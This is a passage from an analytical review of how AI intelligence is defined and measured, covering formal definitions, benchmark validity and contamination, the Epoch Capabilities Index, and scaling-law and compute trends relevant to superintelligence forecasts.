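Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural choices, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. One attempt compared machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation had no stable solution. Another idea is to allow only machines with a short translation to some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. The formula alone therefore cannot settle a close comparison, or one between agents with very different strengths, such as a human and a language model. Not every ranking is arbitrary, though,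 and the order of Legg and Hutter's simple agents seems to stay the same under any reasonable choice of machine.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly either. Finding K for an environment requires showing that no shorter program describes it, but some shorter programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the score by testing agents on a random sample of programs, which would still require choosing a language. They defend the definition by comparing it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which is useful even though no test can prove that a sequence is random. This is a good defence of the definition, but it doesn't provide the numbers a forecaster needs.

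*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection to the weights by rejecting the appeal to Occam's razor on which they depend. An average over all possible environments may also measure something very different from what people care about. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that some agents do better than AIXI on Earth because they start out knowing a good deal about Earth. Google's self-driving system would be a safer driver than AIXI, though AIXI would do better in environments unrelated to driving.

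### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking account of its priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has met before. Skill is the output of this process and doesn't by itself show intelligence, because a developer can use unlimited built-in knowledge or practice to produce high skill at any number of tasks in a system that can hardly generalise.

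*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) defines intelligence as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learning required. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, one after 10 rounds and the other after 10,000, the first is far more intelligent.

The comparison is harder when the starting points differ. Suppose one system needs 1,000 examples and a million bits of built-in knowledge to learn a task, and another needs 10,000 examples but only 100,000 bits. To decide which is more efficient, we need an exchange rate between examples and bits. To compare a person with a language model, we would also have to decide how much of what evolution built into the brain counts as knowledge, and how to compare years of sight and touch with a collection of text. Chollet's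 formal version uses algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that includes Kolmogorov complexity, so it has the same problems with computation and the reference machine.

Chollet's practical solution is to compare AI with humans on tasks that require only knowledge both have. He built a set of visual puzzles, known as ARC, on this principle. This allows a fair comparison, but it again makes humans the reference group.

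Legg and Hutter had considered efficiency and left most of it out of their measure, which rewards learning quickly from data but ignores the computing power an agent uses. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) sensibly treats efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but probably not all of it. The difference matters for superintelligence because a system that needed a million times as much training as a person, and then outperformed everyone at everything, would be unintelligent by Chollet's ratio but superintelligent by the usual definition.

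### Generality and prediction

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes that researchers stop measuring intelligence. It distinguishes three assumptions behind tests of AI: that systems should do well on many tasks (generality), that a fixed set of tasks can represent ability (stability), and that success comes from a real inner trait (realism). It keeps only generality, which it defines as a system's average performance over a distribution of tasks, Q. As evidence against intelligence tests, it shows that users do not always prefer models with higher ARC scores.

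This avoids the unsettled question of whether the g factor reflects a single cause. But someone still has to choose Q. In the two-agent example, A scores higher if Q has mostly Repeat tasks, and B does if it has mostly Alternate tasks.

Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average can mislead, because a system that fails trivial tasks can have the same average as one that fails only the hardest. So they also measure how success is spread across levels of difficulty, and treat a smaller spread as greater generality. By their formula, a system that solves every task up to difficulty 20 and none beyond it is about a third as general as one that stops at difficulty 10. The measure may be useful for describing consistency, but it can't rank systems by ability.

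Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, still hopes for a definition that covers both humans and AI. He borrows his method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a scientific definition of an everyday word can be more or less useful, but not true or false. Zoologists, for example, replaced the old idea of a fish, which included whales, with a narrower one that helped them state general laws. Carnap's criteria are similarity to the everyday concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Chen compares six definitions by these criteria and then proposes that intelligence is the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the predictions.

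Chen believes this definition can end the long debate about how intelligent AI is. It seems unlikely to do so on its own, because anyone who applies it has to decide which predictions to test and what counts as a benefit to a person or a machine.

### The argument that there is no ladder

These definitions all face the problem of combining different abilities into one number, and some critics think there is no correct way to do it. The technology writer Kevin Kelly makes this case in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium. He argues that if intelligence were a single dimension, we should be able to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel, and that no scientific evidence supports any such ranking. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do. A calculator is far better than people at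 arithmetic but can't do anything else.

Kelly concludes that minds differ in kind and that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He also argues from engineering that every design involves trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind cannot match specialised ones at their own tasks. He notes that machines as a group have long exceeded human physical abilities, but no single machine beats an average person at everything. The philosopher Tim Crane also rejects the idea of a scale in an interview by Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*.

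The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, makes a similar objection to forecasts of AI catastrophe. He says forecasters treat intelligence as a quantity of power and extrapolate it from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing superintelligence. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Pinker continued the dispute in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), published in Quillette in November. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire of the exchange, gives Pinker a point for calling intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir.

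Kelly also makes the point about experiments, with the example that nobody can cure cancer by thinking about the existing literature. The point is sound, and it is a reason to expect slower progress wherever experiments take time. But it doesn't imply that superintelligence is impossible, because the usual definitions require a system to exceed the best humans rather than to know everything, and the best humans also need experiments.

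The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point AI will exceed humans. He thinks this argument needs no deeper theory. He also cites studies that found a general factor in the abilities of rats and of primates, and across animal species. These studies are a good answer to Kelly's claim that no common measure exists, though a correlation across species allows exceptions such as the squirrel.

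Alexander finds the same pattern in AI, where the models that translate best also write the best sonnets. This evidence is weaker because he compares successive generations, and almost any two things that improve over time will correlate, as shoe size and vocabulary do among children of different ages. Ranking GPT-6 above GPT-3 also doesn't show where humans belong in the sequence. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually and says that nobody has a compelling reason to put the limit just below human level, but that alone is no reason to put it above human level.

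His stronger evidence is the record of past predictions. In 2022, when GPT-3 could not reliably add one trophy to two, Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 did the sum easily, and an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Treating intelligence as something that grows gave the better forecast, even if intelligence is not strictly a quantity.

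### Exceeding humans task by task

A system that does better than the best humans at every task that matters exceeds them however we weight the tasks, so we can define superintelligence without ranking all agents on a single scale. For example, a third agent that earns 0.95 in Repeat and 0.85 in Alternate would beat A and B on every machine, because it earns more than either of them in both environments. When Robbins asks Alexander "Smarter at what?", the answer can then be "at each task on a stated list". Kelly's squirrel is not a counterexample, because the definition requires superiority at virtually every cognitive task and so allows a few exceptions.

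The list has to leave some environments out. Leike and Hutter proved that, across all computable environments, no agent can do at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere. For any two agents that behave differently, some environment rewards exactly what the weaker one does and punishes everything else. Most such environments interest no one, so excluding them is reasonable, but people have to decide which tasks matter. Once they have, Kelly's claim that no single machine will beat us at everything can be tested on those tasks.

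The task-by-task reply therefore keeps "superintelligence" meaningful without requiring intelligence to be a quantity, which Joel Michell considers unproven. But it ranks one system above another only when that system does better at almost every task. Today's AI systems do better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so for now the comparison can't rank them against people overall or measure the distance between them. As Chen complains, many people expect AI to surpass humans, but nobody can say how wide the gap is.

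Counting the tasks at which AI exceeds the best humans doesn't measure how far it is from superintelligence. Suppose that AI exceeds them at 60 of 100 tasks one year and 80 the next. The last 20 may take much longer than another year, because they may be much harder than the others. The count also depends on how we divide up the work. If we split programming into 30 tasks and keep nursing as one, progress in programming will look like general progress. And the count can miss progress, because a system slightly below the best humans at all 100 tasks scores 0, and one small improvement could take it to 100.

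A forecaster who wants to give a date therefore has to measure something else, such as test scores or the length of tasks AI can finish, and show that it predicts when the remaining human advantages will disappear.

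## Tests of AI systems and what their scores show

Most of the numbers in forecasts of superintelligence come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score AI systems. Each benchmark uses tasks that can be graded as a proxy for an abstract ability, such as reasoning.

### How a benchmark works

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In the well-known benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve school math word problems, and the metric is exact match, meaning an answer is correct only if it is the same as the stored one. The score is the percentage of correct answers.

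Even a simple percentage score needs interpretation. On questions with four options, a system that guesses will score about 25%, and mistakes in the answer key can keep a perfect system below 100%. Marking is harder for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an examination of ten agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven of them. In one case, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks.

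The software around a model also affects its score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% on the same test when the software preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Both results are valid, but comparing two models' scores means little unless the models ran in comparable software.

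### Leaked questions, narrow samples and full marks

Data contamination occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data. A developer can get some of the same advantage by training on close imitations of the questions. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) discusses FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from experts. OpenAI paid for the work, and the two organisations kept this quiet until OpenAI announced its o3 model and advertised the model's FrontierMath score. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. The paper also quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said that the results for Meta's Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" because the team used different models for different benchmarks.

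In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of such gaming across the industry. They compared models' results on benchmarks that AI companies cite in their publicity with results on benchmarks the companies never mention. Models did better on the publicised ones, but only by the equivalent of two or three months of progress, and a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Gaming therefore probably explains little of the overall rise in scores, although the comparison would miss a company that trained for a benchmark and never published its result.

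Narrow sampling is harder to fix, because any test includes only a small sample of the possible questions. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. The problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers. Tests can also omit whole subjects. *Measurement Without Validity* reports that an analysis of almost 195,000 benchmark questions found none that tested autonomous AI development, the ability that matters most to forecasts of rapid self-improvement.

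The remaining problem is saturation, when the best systems score so high that a test no longer tells them apart. Epoch AI finds that this tends to happen within one to three years. ARC Prize's *Results* lists five recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that all score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the original version of François Chollet's visual puzzles, though they may differ a great deal in ability. According to the blog post *A benchmark is a sensor*, a thousand questions of similar difficulty separate systems very well, but only near that level, while spreading the same number over very different difficulties covers a wide range but gives noisier results at each point.

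Very low scores are just as uninformative. ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, consists of small, unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-6 Astra solved most of the test within months, much sooner than anyone extrapolating from those scores would have expected.

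### How often benchmarks lack a definition or evidence

Bean and colleagues reviewed how researchers build benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model then narrowed them to 522. Twenty-nine experts read those 522 and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

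About 78% of the papers defined the ability their benchmark was meant to measure, but only 52% of those definitions were widely agreed on. Some 59% of the benchmarks therefore had either a contested definition or none. Almost 47% of the papers offered no evidence that the score measured the intended ability. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most papers a reader could not tell whether a small lead was due to chance. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

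These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgment. Two reviewers separately read a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The reviewers were also lenient about evidence of validity, since they accepted an author's suggestion that a design reflected what users want. A stricter review would probably have found more gaps. But a benchmark without a stated definition may still measure something useful, and the review doesn't cover the newest tests.

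### From a benchmark to real work

A sound benchmark may still provide little evidence about performance on other tasks. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model that does well on legal questions when given the relevant text. The model may be good at legal reasoning in general, or only at answering questions about a text it has been given. Both explanations fit its scores, but they predict different results on a legal memo that requires finding the current law. More questions of the same kind would not help to decide between them.

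Reynolds's main point is that combining two good studies does not necessarily produce a good argument. For example, one study might find that a model answers legal questions well, and another that lawyers at a certain firm catch most of the errors in its memos. Because the studies concern different tasks and products, together they don't show that a model with a higher benchmark score will give the firm's clients better advice. The argument is conceptual, and Reynolds runs no experiment on real products, but he cites a case in which companies claimed that the way they had built their legal research tools kept them free of invented facts. Independent researchers tested the tools and found invented or false material on more than 17% of queries.

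*Measurement Without Validity* describes a similar gap in tests where a language model plays the part of a customer. Agents' success rates changed by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with real people, simulated customers made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. William Caban, the paper's author, suggests that losses of valid information multiply across the stages of a test, so one that keeps 70% at one stage, 80% at the next and 75% at the last keeps only 42% overall. He offers this as a rough guide and not a theorem, and nobody has yet measured all three stages for any of the benchmarks he examined.

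### A common factor in AI scores

Combining many benchmarks that have different faults might cancel some of those faults out. This works best if the scores share a common factor, as human test scores do. In *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-like Capabilities in Large Language Models*, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) looked for a common factor in the results of 591 language models on 12 tests. The scores correlated positively and produced a strong general factor. Models with more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, scored higher on this factor, although the gains diminished with size. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflected something like intelligence or only achievement, which is what school exams measure.

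Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a similar pattern in 2025 using a related statistical method and newer models. Ho and colleagues report that two components explained most of the variation in the benchmark scores he analyzed. One was general capability, and Burnham called the other "Claudiness" because it combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models at the time.

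A common factor among AI models is easy to explain without anything like human g, because making models larger and training them on more text improves almost every skill at once. The strength of the factor depends on which models a researcher includes. Suppose each test score is the sum of a part due to size and an unrelated part with a variance of 1. In a collection that runs from tiny models to huge ones, the part due to size might have a variance of 9, so any two tests would correlate at 9 ÷ 10 = 0.9. Among models of nearly equal size, that variance might be 0.25, and the same two tests would correlate at 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.2.

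Shared training adds to the effect. Many public models are modified copies of a few originals, so 591 models are far fewer than 591 independent cases. Companies also train on much of the same internet text. The factor can still be real, because size and training may well produce a broad ability. But a future system with a different design or training could break the pattern.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

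Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from item response theory, in which a person's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. Ho and colleagues apply the same idea to whole benchmarks:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

- C is the model's capability.
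- D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model scores 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which is high if its tasks are all about equally hard.
- σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps every score between 0 and 100%.

Ho and colleagues put GPT-5's capability at 2.65 and GPT-4's at 1.60. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts a score of σ(1.3), or 79%, for GPT-5 and σ(−0.8), or 31%, for GPT-4.

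Nobody knows C, D or α in advance, so a computer adjusts them together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the observed ones. Researchers can then compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 50% on a hard one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. If a third model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one, the hard one must be 2 units more difficult, because σ(2) is 88%. Model B is therefore 2 units more capable than model A.

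The 2025 version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, agent tasks, knowledge and writing. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The scale has no maximum and includes no human scores.

Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Non-reasoning models improved by about 6 points a year. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. Claude Fable 5's 90% interval, 159 to 166, overlaps with those of several rivals, so the order at the top is uncertain. In November, Epoch's newsletter reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, with OpenAI's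 GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level.

A jump from 162 to 174 in five months is twice what the trend predicts, but part of it may come from a change in the calculation. Epoch AI recalculates every score as new results arrive, and on November 4 it also adopted a new statistical model. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 150 in the trend data and 152 on Epoch's *Claude Opus 4.5* page, although the AI system has not changed.

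### Why the equal steps are a convention

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Forecasters need an interval scale like this, but benchmark data don't establish that the ECI is one, because the same data fit other scales equally well.

Ho and colleagues point out the simplest case. If we double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope, all the predictions stay the same. This is harmless, like a change from Celsius to Fahrenheit, because equal steps remain equal. A more serious change is to stretch the scale unevenly. Replace each capability C with A = e^C and each difficulty D with B = e^D, and rewrite the curve as

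score = A^α ÷ (A^α + B^α)

This formula gives exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. In the earlier example, GPT-5 still gets 79% and GPT-4 still gets 31%. The gaps between models, however, are different:

| | Original scale | Stretched scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 14.2 |
| Gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 0.49 | 3.1 |
| Gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | 0.56 | 6.1 |

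On the original scale the two gains are nearly equal, but on the stretched scale the later gain is twice the earlier one. We couldn't use benchmark results to determine which scale is right, because both predict the same results. The choice of curve is also open, since Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0 and 100% fitted as well as the S-curve. The straight line treats a rise from 50% to 60% as equal to one from 85% to 95%, while the S-curve makes the second rise three times as large.

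Researchers can still test some of the structure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, explains that they can apply Luce and Tukey's checks for additive structure to AI systems' success rates, but it lists the free choice of curve among the caveats. There are also good practical reasons to prefer the ECI's version, since capability on this scale rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used in training, and such a simple relation is convenient. The blog post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ because modelling assumptions set the intervals of both.

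The convention matters most for claims that progress is speeding up. Smoothly stretching the scale can make progress appear to accelerate gradually, but it can't create a sudden break in the trend, so a sharp break would be better evidence. Ho and colleagues found a possible break in April 2024, after which the best models improved almost twice as fast. But when they ran the same method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. The critic of the y-axis adds that people design benchmarks around what current models can almost do, so an apparent speedup could come from a change in the tests.

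### Proofs, puzzles and paid work

Like a medical case report on a single patient, the mathematical proofs of 2026 show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. OpenAI published its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem on September 8. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

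These proofs show that AI can contribute to mathematics at the highest level. Calculating a success rate would require a list of the problems that the systems failed to solve as well. The machine's contribution is also hard to separate from the human one. A person worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

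Benchmarks give a rate, and the rates for a single model vary enormously. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's hardest problems. On ARC-AGI-3, the same model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The human standard was fair. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the testers were paid volunteers who saw each game once, had a single attempt and got the same instructions as the AI. ARC Prize also removed or revised games that were too difficult for people, which if anything favoured the humans.

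AI agents have improved very quickly at paid work, but the best model still falls short of a professional on most projects. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reports 41.3% for that model, the highest score it lists, and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a similar result from the same month. Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard it sets for employees.

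One likely reason for the difference is that puzzles and proofs have clear rules and a definite end. R&D World reports that ARC Prize itself does not consider a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 proof of artificial general intelligence, because the games are bounded and deterministic (the same action always has the same effect).

Performance can be uneven even across tests that share a name and a purpose. These are some of the results that ARC Prize published in October and November 2026:

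| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

Inkling 2 Small scores only two points below the leaders on ARC-AGI-1 but fails almost completely on ARC-AGI-3, so someone who saw only its ARC-AGI-1 score would badly misjudge it.

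### Is there an IQ for AI?

Critics of the idea of an "AI IQ" point to this unevenness. Human abilities go together in familiar ways, but AI systems have gained abilities in an order few people expected. Computers mastered chess decades before they could describe a photograph, and later models wrote good rhyming verse while they still miscounted the letters in a word. The critics argue that if a single number measured general ability, we should have been able to use it to predict which abilities would come next.

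Human IQ doesn't meet that standard either. It improves our predictions of what a person can do but doesn't tell us exactly, and we can check whether an AI index does the same. Ho and colleagues tested theirs against time horizons, a separate measure based on the length of tasks that a model can complete. They used about 60% of the models to relate the two measures, then predicted the time horizons of the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation (on a logarithmic scale). Individual benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%, and some, such as SWE-Bench Verified and LiveBench, gave worse predictions than using no benchmark at all. The choice of benchmarks also seems to matter little for the overall ranking. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared the ECI with an index made from different benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across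 118 model versions.

A single index can therefore predict performance on tasks that weren't used to calculate it, so the strong claim that general capability is meaningless for AI is wrong. But the successful predictions were for models and tasks similar to those already in the data. Both indices are also built from benchmarks, so their agreement doesn't show that either one measures success in real work. The Remote Labor Index provides a small check against real work. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra by about five points on the ECI and completes almost twice as many freelance projects to a professional standard. The ECI would predict which model does better, but not that a five-point lead would correspond to such a large difference in completed projects.

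Forecasting superintelligence requires extrapolating much further from the data. Ho and colleagues extend their trend to October 2028 and get a capability score of about 4.4, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. They acknowledge that it is unclear what this score means, or what tasks a system two "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps" beyond today's best could perform. To identify a score at which AI exceeds the best humans at nearly everything, researchers would have to score those humans on the same scale and add tasks hard enough to separate them from the machines.

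## Measured trends in computing: chips, training and prediction error

Computing has several natural units, unlike benchmark scores. Engineers can count transistors, operations and dollars on scales with a true zero, so "ten times as much" has a definite meaning. Many forecasts of superintelligence therefore start from the growth of computing power and add an assumption about how much intelligence it will produce.

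### Chips and training runs

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling about every year. In 1975 he forecast a doubling every two years, which became known as Moore's law. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, has 80 billion. That is 25 doublings in 51 years, or about one every two years. But the H100 has nearly 70 times the area of the 4004, so the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled only about every 2.7 years.

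Until about 2005, smaller transistors also let chips run at higher clock speeds. Since then, heat has limited clock speeds to a few billion cycles a second, and manufacturers have added more processors that work in parallel. Extrapolating both trends in 2000 would have predicted transistor counts correctly but greatly overestimated clock speeds.

Computing has also become cheaper. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu analyzed 470 graphics processors released since 2006 and estimated that the computing speed a dollar buys had doubled about every two and a half years.

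The computing power used to train the largest AI models (training compute) grew much faster, because companies bought more chips and ran them for longer. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán estimated in 2024 that it had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020, and outside estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023, are around 2 × 10²⁵.

If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the largest training runs of late 2026 would need about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶. The trend concerns only the largest runs, so another company may have kept to it. But outsiders can no longer infer a model's ability from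 an assumed amount of compute.

Physics sets limits on computing, though some are very distant. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. The type of transistor in today's chips has a nearer limit. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that such chips could become about 200 times more energy-efficient. If efficiency doubled every two and a half years, they would reach that limit in about 19 years. A different kind of hardware might then continue the trend, but past data on silicon chips can't show that it will.

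### The power law for prediction error

Language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly they do this on text they haven't seen. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If a model gave the correct tokens probabilities of 50% and 10%, its loss would be (0.69 + 2.30) ÷ 2 = 1.50. Perfect prediction would give 0. Researchers also call this number log-perplexity.

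Loss falls with training compute in a very regular way, known as a scaling law:

L(C) = E + a × C^(−b)

- L is the loss and C is the training compute.
- E is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of compute removes because text is partly unpredictable.
- a × C^(−b) is the reducible loss. The exponent b determines how fast it shrinks.

Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.05 in 2020. With that exponent, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05) = 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the reducible loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. The total loss falls more slowly because part of it is irreducible. If a model's loss is 1.0 and half of that is irreducible, ten times the compute lowers it only to about 0.95.

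Some of the trends in the 2020 paper held over a more than ten-millionfold range. Later work changed the details but kept the general form. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models in 2022 and concluded that developers should train a model of a given size on much more text. Besiroglu and colleagues re-examined part of that data in 2024 and found that one of the DeepMind team's three methods had produced wrong estimates, but a corrected power law still fitted the data.

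Researchers have also used scaling laws to make successful predictions. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. Meta fitted a law to training runs of up to 10²² operations and used it to plan a model that took almost 4 × 10²⁵. Few claims about AI do better on the five tests. Scaling laws have an exact definition, small measurement error, support from rival laboratories and a record of correct forecasts. A large enough forecasting error would have counted against them.

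However, public tests do not go far beyond runs of that size. A scaling law also predicts only a model's average error on a particular kind of text, not which tasks a model with that error will be able to do.

### The same ability from less compute

Developers also find ways to get the same result from less compute, and researchers call this improvement algorithmic efficiency. Ho and colleagues, whose benchmark scale became the ECI, estimated in December 2025 that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. They compared the training compute that models from different years needed to reach the same capability score. At that rate, if a model takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train this year, an equally capable one would need 10²⁴ next year.

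The estimate depends on outsiders' figures for compute. If those figures are too high for recent models, as Kaplan says they are for Claude, the true improvement has been faster than estimated. "Algorithmic" is also a loose label, because it covers every gain that is not due to compute, including gains from better training data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated these causes with an experiment. They took a typical public model design and a typical public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. For models trained with 10¹⁹ operations, better data had improved efficiency 12-fold and better designs had improved it 3.7-fold.

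Those gains multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, much less than Ho's sixfold. Both figures can be right, because Patel and Han studied only pretraining, with public methods and tiny models. They warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, and that better designs may be valuable mainly because they make very large training runs possible.

Companies estimate efficiency by comparing models' loss. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* fits a scaling law to the company's own models and calculates how much compute they would need to match a competitor's loss on unseen mathematics problems. It reports that Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, used 58 times as much compute as Magic's models would need. Magic measures loss per byte of text because models split text into tokens differently, and it marks where its curve extends beyond its largest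 training run. But Magic tested its own product, so an independent replication would be more convincing.

### OpenAI and Anthropic publish their loss curves

AI companies rarely publish the pretraining loss of their best models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released figures going back to GPT-3.5 and proposed loss as a shared measure for pacing AI development. OpenAI tests its models on its own private code. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes that quotes OpenAI staff, explains that OpenAI uses this code because it has never been public, so a model can't have memorised it.

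GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 and GPT-6.2 Astra's is 0.761, so the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR.

Some of this could be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's test set is small and that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens. But that change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it can't easily explain a break in 2026. OpenAI may also have trained its newer models on more code, which would help them on this test.

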